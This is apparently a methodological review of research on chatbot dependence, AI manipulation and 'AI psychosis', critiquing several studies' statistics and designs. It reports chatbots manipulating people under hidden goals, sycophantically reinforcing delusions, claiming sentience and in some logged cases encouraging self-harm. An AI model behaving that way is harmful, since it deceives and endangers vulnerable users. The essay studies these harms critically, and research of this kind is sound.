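A less obvious explanation is that one score is more stable than the other. Suppose that neither problem affects the other, but some adolescents have a lasting temperament that makes them prone to both, so that depression and dependence correlate at .15 both within a wave and across waves. The cross-lagged path to a score is then

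β = r(1 − s) / (1 − r²)

where r is the .15 and s is how strongly the predicted score correlates with itself across the two waves. If s is .80 for depression and .40 for dependence, the path from depression to dependence is .09 and the reverse path is .03. That resembles the published pattern, although neither problem has any effect on the other in this example. Depression would seem to come first only because there is more unexplained change in dependence for it to predict.

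Researchers can't separate this from a real effect with only two waves of data. With three or more, they can estimate each person's usual levels of distress and dependence, then test whether people become more dependent than usual after being more distressed than usual. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied a model that does this, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, to older adults.

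### Later longitudinal studies

Some newer studies survey people three times so that they can measure a suspected cause, the process it sets off and the outcome at different times. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) uses this design to test whether students who feel insecure without AI seek its reassurance to avoid uncertainty and difficult feelings, and whether doing so leaves them more anxious. It also separates dependence from frequent use, which may be a productive way to study.

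*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026) found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were later less lonely. Each standard deviation of support was associated with a loneliness score about 0.9 points lower on a scale from 8 to 32. But these students also became more anxious about social interaction, and students with more of this anxiety were later lonelier. According to the study, these results should not be read as causal. A chatbot might comfort shy students while giving them less practice with people, or students who were already withdrawing might value the chatbot more.

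Research on older technologies gives some reason to expect AI dependence and distress to affect each other. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* reports that multi-wave studies have found that smartphone addiction and depression predict each other. Jiang (2025) suggests that treating depressive symptoms early may keep related problems from developing in college students with symptoms of internet addiction. If distress also comes first with AI, treating it would probably help more than limiting access to the chatbot.

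### The MIT and OpenAI trial

An experiment can separate cause from selection, but only for the factors the experimenters assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants in the United States used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

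The outcomes were four questionnaire scores:

- loneliness, on the eight-item UCLA scale
- socialization with other people, on a six-item scale of contact with family and friends
- emotional dependence, on a "craving" scale written for relationships between people and adapted to chatbots
- problematic use, on a scale of excessive and compulsive ChatGPT use

The study had no control group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that the season could explain both changes.

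Their analysis of the weekly scores gives these estimates, in points on each scale. It compares the voices with text and the topics with open-ended conversation.

| | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialization (0–5) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice (assigned) | −.02 | .01 | −.02 | −.01 |
| Engaging voice (assigned) | −.02 | .01 | −.05 | −.01 |
| Non-personal topics (assigned) | .03 | −.02 | −.01 | .01 |
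| Personal topics (assigned) | .02 | .00 | −.02 | −.02 |
| One standard deviation more daily use (chosen) | .03 | −.03 | .03 | .02 |

Only the last row is statistically significant. The trial offers good evidence that people who use a chatbot more end up slightly lonelier and more dependent than others with the same starting scores. But because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the required minimum, it doesn't establish that the extra use is the cause.

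The paper's main conclusions about voice and topic come from a second analysis, which uses only the final scores. In that analysis, people assigned to either voice were significantly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. But the published table lists 981 observations and 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis counted each person about five times. Correcting for this would make the standard errors about 2.2 times larger. The engaging voice would still be significantly associated with less dependence (−.11 points) and, barely, with less problematic use (−.04). No other effect of voice or topic would remain significant, but all four associations with daily use would.

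Even the two surviving effects don't cleanly compare the assigned groups, because both analyses control for daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was a heavier user than most of the text group but typical of the engaging-voice group. Controlling for use treats these two people as equivalent, which undoes some of the randomization. The researchers also measured starting dependence only after the first week, when the assigned version could already have affected it, and they excluded people who didn't keep to their assigned version.

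*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a published critique, argues that people who were more distressed at the start may have used the chatbot more. Its example is an imagined participant, Jonny, whose loneliness falls from 32 to 22 but who still ends the study lonelier than most. Fang and colleagues controlled for starting loneliness, which removes much of this problem but not all of it, because one questionnaire measures a person's usual loneliness imperfectly. If daily use correlated at .15 with loneliness at both the start and the end, and the two loneliness scores correlated at .85 with each other, the formula from the adolescent example would give a coefficient of about .02 even when use has no effect. The published coefficient, in the same units, is about .04.

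The critique proposes analysing how much each person changed, which would remove this bias but could create another. People who turn to the chatbot in an unusually lonely week would tend to feel better later anyway, so the chatbot would appear to have helped them.

One regression in the paper comes close to a test of added prediction, because it controls for starting loneliness, daily use and dozens of other characteristics. In that regression, early emotional dependence did not significantly predict final loneliness, and starting loneliness did not significantly predict final dependence. The second result differs from the finding on distressed adolescents, but the participants here were adults, the measurements were a few weeks apart, and some control variables were measured at the end of the trial.

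Severe dependence was also rare in this sample. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a companion paper from the same project, found that dependence and problematic use rose significantly among the heaviest users. To learn whether heavy use causes these increases, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by giving a random half of heavy users a daily limit.

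### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Benchmarks and coding schemes often count behaviours that seem likely to do harm, such as playing on a user's fears. In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such a count predicts what happens to the people exposed to those behaviours. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports on 10,101 participants in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

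Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, their opinion on an issue such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants in the control condition instead read flip cards that also favoured one side, so the study compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

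Akbulut and colleagues recorded two kinds of change in belief. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as "flipped" if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. In finance, the "belief" was how participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, it was a preference between two invented supplements.

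Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by giving up or risking part of a small bonus. The organizations and investments were fictitious, which the researchers revealed afterwards.

These percentages are calculated from the published counts:

| Domain | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
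| Policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
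| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model was most persuasive in finance. On policy, the versions with and without manipulative instructions both changed beliefs and got more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations was not significant. In health, the model did no better than the cards at getting people to act, and the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs. The health cards may have been hard to beat, since they looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health.

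### Whether manipulative cues predicted the outcomes

To measure manipulation itself, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model label the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the user's perception
- casting doubt on the user's environment, such as the news media
- false promises
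- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed policy beliefs and behaviour about equally often, with no detectable difference between them.

In individual conversations, participants were less likely to move towards the model's goal when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it had disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. They conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether the cues succeed, and that evaluators should measure frequency and success separately.

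This doesn't show that appeals to fear fail. The model may have resorted to them when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues could test this by assigning single cues at random, so that some participants hear an appeal to fear however the conversation is going.

Poor measurement could also hide a real link between a category and harm. The labelling model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% accurate on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, Krippendorff's alpha was .15 between the model and experts, and slightly below zero between experts and laypeople. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, a count of such appeals will predict very little.

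The choice of outcome also limits the conclusions. Moving money to a safer fund isn't harm, and neither is being persuaded by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and treat it as a proxy for harm, because harming participants would be unethical. A closer proxy would compare people's choices with goals they stated beforehand. For example, a participant who said they needed the money next year but chose the risky fund would count as worse off.

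Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The paper cites this as evidence that findings on manipulation in one country may not apply in another. But the comparisons combine all three conditions, including the flip cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition, whatever they had read or heard. To show that the AI's influence varied, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and flip-card results across countries.

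### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose that a category passes all these tests and a company wants to use it to find users in trouble. Severe problems are probably rare. In this example 0.1% of users have one, which is about as common as the most serious reality distortion ratings were among Claude conversations. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the users who have the problem, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves alone 99% of those who don't. Among 100,000 users:

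| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged users have the problem, or about 8%. The general formula is

share of flags that are true = (p × sens) / (p × sens + (1 − p) × (1 − spec))

where p is the prevalence. Even with perfect sensitivity, the share would only rise to about 9%, because nearly all the errors come from the huge number of unaffected users. Specificity matters much more. At 99.9%, about 47% of flags would be true.

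Prevalence matters as much. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the problem, the original detector would be right about 91% of the time. As with the companionship detector, results from a sample with many real cases don't hold in ordinary use.

Checking everyone repeatedly adds to the false alarms. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, about 41% of unaffected users would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably recur for the same people, such as novelists who write about despair.

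A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Another detector with the same accuracy but independent errors would leave 81 true cases and about 10 false ones. But two language models given the same messages will often make the same mistakes, so a conversation with a trained person would be a better second check.

### Why a valid category may be unfit for automatic intervention

The same detector could serve a researcher well. Suppose a company wants to know whether a redesigned chatbot halves the number of severe cases. It gives the new version to a random half of its users and counts flags. The redesign should reduce them from 1,089 to about 1,045 per 100,000, and the company could detect this difference reliably with about 840,000 users in each group. Most of the flags would still be wrong, but false alarms would be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between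 them would still be informative. (This assumes that the redesign doesn't change how people write, which could alter the false alarms as well.)

An automatic intervention lacks this protection because it acts on every flag. The company would wrongly flag 11 people for every one it flagged correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the intervention does to the people wrongly flagged. A suggestion to take a break takes up a few seconds of their time. Locking their accounts or contacting a relative could do serious damage, and people who learned of it might stop telling the chatbot anything personal.

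Phang and colleagues make a similar distinction for the classifiers they used to find emotional conversations on ChatGPT. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of individual interactions. They also note that marking a whole conversation when any one message triggers a classifier produces more false positives in long conversations. Researchers studying overall patterns can adjust for length, but a company that acted on each mark would disproportionately target people who have long conversations.

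The intervention also has to help the people who are flagged. If distress leads people to use chatbots, and the chatbot gives them some relief, cutting them off could make things worse even when every flag is accurate. To test this, the company would need to offer the intervention to a random half of flagged users and compare how the two halves were doing some months later.

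## Judging a proposed clinical syndrome: AI psychosis

A company's detector can pick out users in trouble without anyone knowing what is wrong with them. The term "AI psychosis" seems to explain what is wrong because it sounds like the name of an illness. Psychosis is a state in which people lose touch with reality, usually through delusions, hallucinations or disorganized speech. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it.

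### From case reports to a descriptive term

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Journalists later reported cases that seemed to fit his description. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) cites a Canadian television report about two men. One, aged 26, developed delusions about a simulation after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT and was hospitalized. The other, aged 47, became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed.

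Psychiatrists also published cases. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. A chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy. López González describes what appears to be the same woman in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, and reports that she had worked on language models and had been going without sleep. Since lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, even this well-documented case has more than one possible explanation.

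Hudon and Stip use "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new diagnosis. Other terms differ in what they imply about cause and diagnosis. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* discusses "AI-induced psychosis" as a proposed construct, a term that implies AI is the cause. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* reports that the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because AI may not be the cause. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, write of "AI-associated delusions". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chose "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

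### Four claims under one name

Imagine a man who sleeps badly, suspects that his neighbours are watching him, and spends his nights asking a chatbot about them. A month later he believes that the chatbot has chosen him for a mission, and his family takes him to hospital. Someone who calls this AI psychosis could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it implies about this man |
|---|---|
| AI use causes new psychosis | Without the chatbot, he would have stayed well |
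| AI use worsens existing psychosis | He was already becoming ill, and the chatbot made the illness more severe |
| AI supplies the content of delusions | He would have become just as ill anyway, but might have received his mission from the television |
| AI psychosis is a distinct syndrome | His illness resembles that of similar patients, and differs from schizophrenia or mania in more than its subject |

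The claim about content is the easiest to support, because delusions have long incorporated new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with parts such as invisible wires connected to the bed. New content gives little reason for a new diagnosis, and psychiatrists never needed a separate diagnosis for patients who believed the television was sending them messages.

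Proof that chatbots cause psychosis wouldn't establish a syndrome either. A divorce, for example, can trigger a depression that is otherwise like any other. Conversely, patients could share an unusual pattern of symptoms even if chatbots only worsened psychosis they already had.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and searched the hospital's records to see how common the problem was. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classified 28 (0.013%) as having AI psychosis. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, and Psychiatric News summarized them in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

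The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the procedure. The researchers searched the records for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records that turned out not to be about AI, and those in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes. The search covered about 578,000 encounters and left 187, with 73 patients, according to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. The raters sorted these patients into three groups:

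| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had worsened symptoms ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

They also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, using a typology of four roles that the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed earlier in the year.

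| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Reinforced distorted ideas that the patient already had | 18 |
| Object | Became the focus of the patient's delusions | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone who had been well | 3 |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 1 |

(Another account of the study lists no co-authors and one case without a role.)

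Only three cases were catalysts, so the chatbot had some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. The raters seldom concluded that a chatbot had started a psychosis, even among people with no earlier psychosis. Their judgments mostly support the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis. The "object" cases are closer to the claim about content, and the only recorded difference between them and the third group may be that a clinician noted the patient's chatbot use.

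A Danish team that included Østergaard found similar cases in patients' records. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that chatbots had reinforced false beliefs in some patients and encouraged self-harm or aggravated eating disorders in others. Moore and colleagues report that the notes of 38 patients suggested chatbots had played a harmful role.

### What clinicians' notes leave out

The figure of 0.013% is probably too low, because a keyword search finds chatbot use only if a clinician wrote it down. Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbot use. If they had asked one affected patient in ten and recorded every answer, the true number of affected patients would be about 280.

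The denominator also includes everyone treated for depression, anxiety or anything else, whether or not they used chatbots. A doctor whose patient has psychosis and uses ChatGPT would want to know how often such use makes psychosis worse. The raters thought it had in 28 of the 45 patients with recorded chatbot use, or 62%. That figure is surely too high, since clinicians have little reason to record harmless use, such as looking up a recipe. The true rate lies somewhere between 0.013% and 62%, and the records can't narrow it much further.

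Missing notes could also explain part of the finding about first episodes. Lee points out that first-episode patients may have longer initial interviews, in which chatbot use is more likely to come up. Suppose chatbots worsened psychosis in 160 patients, 40 of them in a first episode. If clinicians recorded chatbot use for 17 of those 40 but only 11 of the other 120, first episodes would make up 61% of the recorded cases but only 25% of all cases.

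Only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because longer interviews should turn up harmless chatbot use as well. But clinicians may record harmless use mainly for patients they have known for years, and the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the first-episode share runs from about 4% to 43%. The raters' judgments could also have contributed. A rater can explain a relapse in many other ways when the patient has had schizophrenia for 20 years, but a chatbot stands out in the notes of a young person who has just become ill.

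Judging cause from notes is harder still. The imagined man's family might say he started talking to the chatbot in March and became strange in April. If he had secretly suspected his neighbours since January, the chatbot didn't start his illness, but the notes would make it look as if it had. Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. According to Lee, Sheffield said the study can't determine whether AI use causes psychosis or worsens it.

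The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But about 57% of the study period also came after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Growing chatbot use, and greater awareness among clinicians after the first news stories, could account for the other eight.

### Chat logs from 19 users

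Moore and colleagues examined chatbot logs from 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists had already written about several participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model could be identified, it was mostly GPT-4o.

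The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and talk of self-harm or violence. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed moderately well with the majority of human raters (kappa of .57), and the humans agreed about as well with one another (.61). Agreement varied widely between codes. The model's kappa was only .08 for the code on chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, so results that depend on this code are very unreliable.

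These are some of the findings:

- 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.
- In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was sentient, and all 19 users treated it as sentient at some point.
- In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages.
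- Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in just over half of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%.

The last of these findings is alarming whatever caused the users' delusions. The others are harder to interpret without a comparison group. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the remaining logs contain delusions because of how they were selected. They also count a reply as sycophantic if it summarizes what the user said, which chatbots do in all sorts of conversations. Equally long logs from people who stayed well might contain nearly as much sycophancy. Moore and colleagues themselves say that their codes are meant to describe these users, not to detect delusional conversations.

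Messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, a result that may look more causal than it is. The researchers controlled for how far through the conversation each message came, but not for the conversation's total length. A message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10, regardless of their content. The regression therefore largely shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, perhaps because people who are in love with a chatbot talk to it for longer.

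Chat logs contain evidence that hospital records rarely do. A psychiatrist might write, "Patient says ChatGPT told him he was chosen." The log would show whether the chatbot introduced the idea or agreed after the man suggested it, and whether he already sounded deluded in his first message. But it wouldn't show whether he had been taking drugs or had stopped his medication, or what diagnosis he later received. Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients to share their logs so that it can compare them with clinical information.

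### The amplification spiral

A June 2026 paper by researchers in Britain and Germany proposes a mechanism called the "amplification spiral". It combines three features of chatbots: they mirror the user's way of speaking, generate highly personalized content, and avoid contradicting the user (Dupré, 2026, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*).

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she keeps seeing the same number on licence plates. The chatbot adopts her phrase "the pattern", which makes it sound like someone who understands her. It connects the number to her brother's birthday, which she mentioned last week, adding a detail to the belief that she hadn't thought of. It doesn't suggest coincidence. She looks for more plates and returns the next night with a stronger belief, which the chatbot also mirrors. Unlike a television, which could only give her delusion its subject, the chatbot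 develops the story with her.

Other proposals emphasize different steps. In *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness. Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot partly as a source of stress, because it is available all night and can replace people who would disagree. The remedy depends on the cause, since a less sycophantic chatbot should help if agreement does the damage, but if lost sleep does, a chatbot that argues with the user late into the night could be just as harmful.

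There is some evidence that chatbots behave as the spiral requires. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to such prompts. Lee describes another study, which tested five models on simulated conversations with growing delusions. Some models became less safe as the conversations went on, while others intervened more strongly. These studies don't show what happens to patients. According to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'*, the paper on the spiral presents it as a hypothesis and states that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

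Researchers could test part of the hypothesis safely with healthy volunteers and ordinary mistaken beliefs, such as a harmless superstition. They would build eight versions of a chatbot, with each of the three features switched on or off, and measure how firmly people held the belief before and after using it. If the features work as a spiral, all three together should strengthen beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. A positive result might not apply to delusions, which may not respond to conversation in the same way as ordinary beliefs.

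### Robins and Guze's five criteria

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five ways to validate a diagnosis, which they illustrated with schizophrenia. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* lists them as clinical description, laboratory studies, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. Results from each can be used to revise the others. For example, if follow-up showed that some patients had a different illness, psychiatrists would narrow the clinical description to exclude them.

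The clinical description of AI psychosis is still vague. In an analysis that Lee summarizes, 47 of 102 reports of delusions involved belief in a conscious AI. But *Playing with the dials of belief* describes cases that look more like mania, in which people without any clear delusion neglect food and sleep for a grand project they are working on with a chatbot. The Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. Both differences would be expected in a group with many first episodes, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood and doctors need time to settle on a diagnosis.

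No laboratory test identifies AI psychosis, but *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* notes that no laboratory finding is specific to any psychiatric disorder. Hudon and Stip propose measuring stress physiology alongside AI use, which might help explain how the condition develops.

The evidence is weakest on delimitation. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports a case that occurred together with a substance-induced psychosis, and other patients had been taking stimulants or drugs for Parkinson's disease that act on dopamine. Any of these substances can cause psychosis without a chatbot. The Vanderbilt study couldn't help with delimitation because the researchers kept only patients who already had a psychotic diagnosis, so someone whose illness fitted no existing category might never have entered the sample.

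Neither the Vanderbilt records nor the chat logs include a follow-up or family study. If most patients later developed schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, "AI psychosis" would look like an early stage of a familiar illness. High rates of schizophrenia among their relatives would support the same conclusion.

Established diagnoses don't do well on these criteria either. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* calls it "the great shock of the past forty years" that the categories in the American diagnostic manual have not met them. Patients often have several disorders at once, their diagnoses change over time, and different disorders run in the same family. It would therefore be unfair to reject AI psychosis for failing tests that schizophrenia doesn't fully pass. But researchers have studied the course and inheritance of schizophrenia for decades, while a recent review,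 *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on invented cases.

*The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* describes a later scheme by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler that counts precipitating factors among the evidence for a diagnosis. Chatbot use, like stress, might precipitate several kinds of psychosis. Doctors would then have good reason to ask patients about it, but that would not justify adding a new diagnosis.

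### Whether to keep the label

The main objection to "AI psychosis" is that the term names a cause nobody has established. A doctor who accepts the label too quickly may also not check for mania or drug use, which need different treatment. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports a more basic doubt from Torous. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients at his Boston hospital, but it never came.

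That observation is compatible with the Vanderbilt results. Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is about one every six weeks across a large medical centre, too few for any individual psychiatrist to experience as a wave. The Vanderbilt researchers conclude that the phenomenon is infrequent but real, which seems right if "phenomenon" means psychosis that chatbots appear to have worsened.

The best argument for a label is that it can be useful in practice even if it doesn't name a valid disorder. Sheffield thinks people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are trying to understand strange new experiences, and advises psychiatrists to ask patients regularly about their AI use. A name makes it easier for psychiatrists to remember to ask. Moore and colleagues add that having words for the experience may help more people come forward.

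"AI-associated psychosis" is the better term because it offers these advantages without asserting a cause, but anyone who uses it should specify what the association is. A patient who has never used ChatGPT but thinks it controls the weather has a delusion about AI. Counting that patient together with someone who talked to a chatbot for 14 hours a day would make it harder to learn anything about either.

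### Comparison groups and follow-up

To find out whether there is a distinct syndrome, researchers could recruit people in a first psychotic episode whose delusions developed in conversations with a chatbot, and compare them with several other groups:

| Comparison group | What a lasting difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| First-episode patients who used chatbots only for everyday tasks | The delusional conversations matter, and not just chatbot use |
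| First-episode patients with delusions about AI who didn't use chatbots | Conversation adds something beyond new content |
| First-episode patients who had neither | The illness differs from familiar psychosis |
| Patients with substance-induced psychosis | The illness differs from other psychoses with an apparent trigger |

Clinicians would have to ask everyone the same questions about chatbots, drugs and sleep, which would remove the bias that longer interviews introduce. The people who later assess symptoms shouldn't know each patient's group. Including equally heavy users who stayed well would also help, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a feature of the patients' chats was unusual.

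The researchers would then follow the patients for at least two years and record relapses, medication, final diagnoses and illness among relatives. If AI psychosis is a distinct syndrome, patients might recover soon after they stop using the chatbot, seldom relapse unless they return to it, and have few relatives with psychosis. If it is familiar psychosis with new content, they should relapse about as often as other first-episode patients, and some of their later delusions should be unrelated to AI.

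The study would need several hospitals to recruit enough patients. If 60% of the chatbot group and 30% of the comparison group stayed well for two years, researchers would need about 42 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vanderbilt recorded 17 suitable first-episode patients in more than three years.

Patients who stop using a chatbot may recover faster because they were less ill to begin with. Researchers could account for this by giving all patients standard treatment and offering a random half extra help to stop or limit their chatbot use. Faster recovery in that half would be good evidence that continued use prolongs psychosis. It wouldn't show that chatbots start psychosis. That would require chat logs from people who became ill, dating from before their first symptoms, and logs from similar people who didn't become ill.
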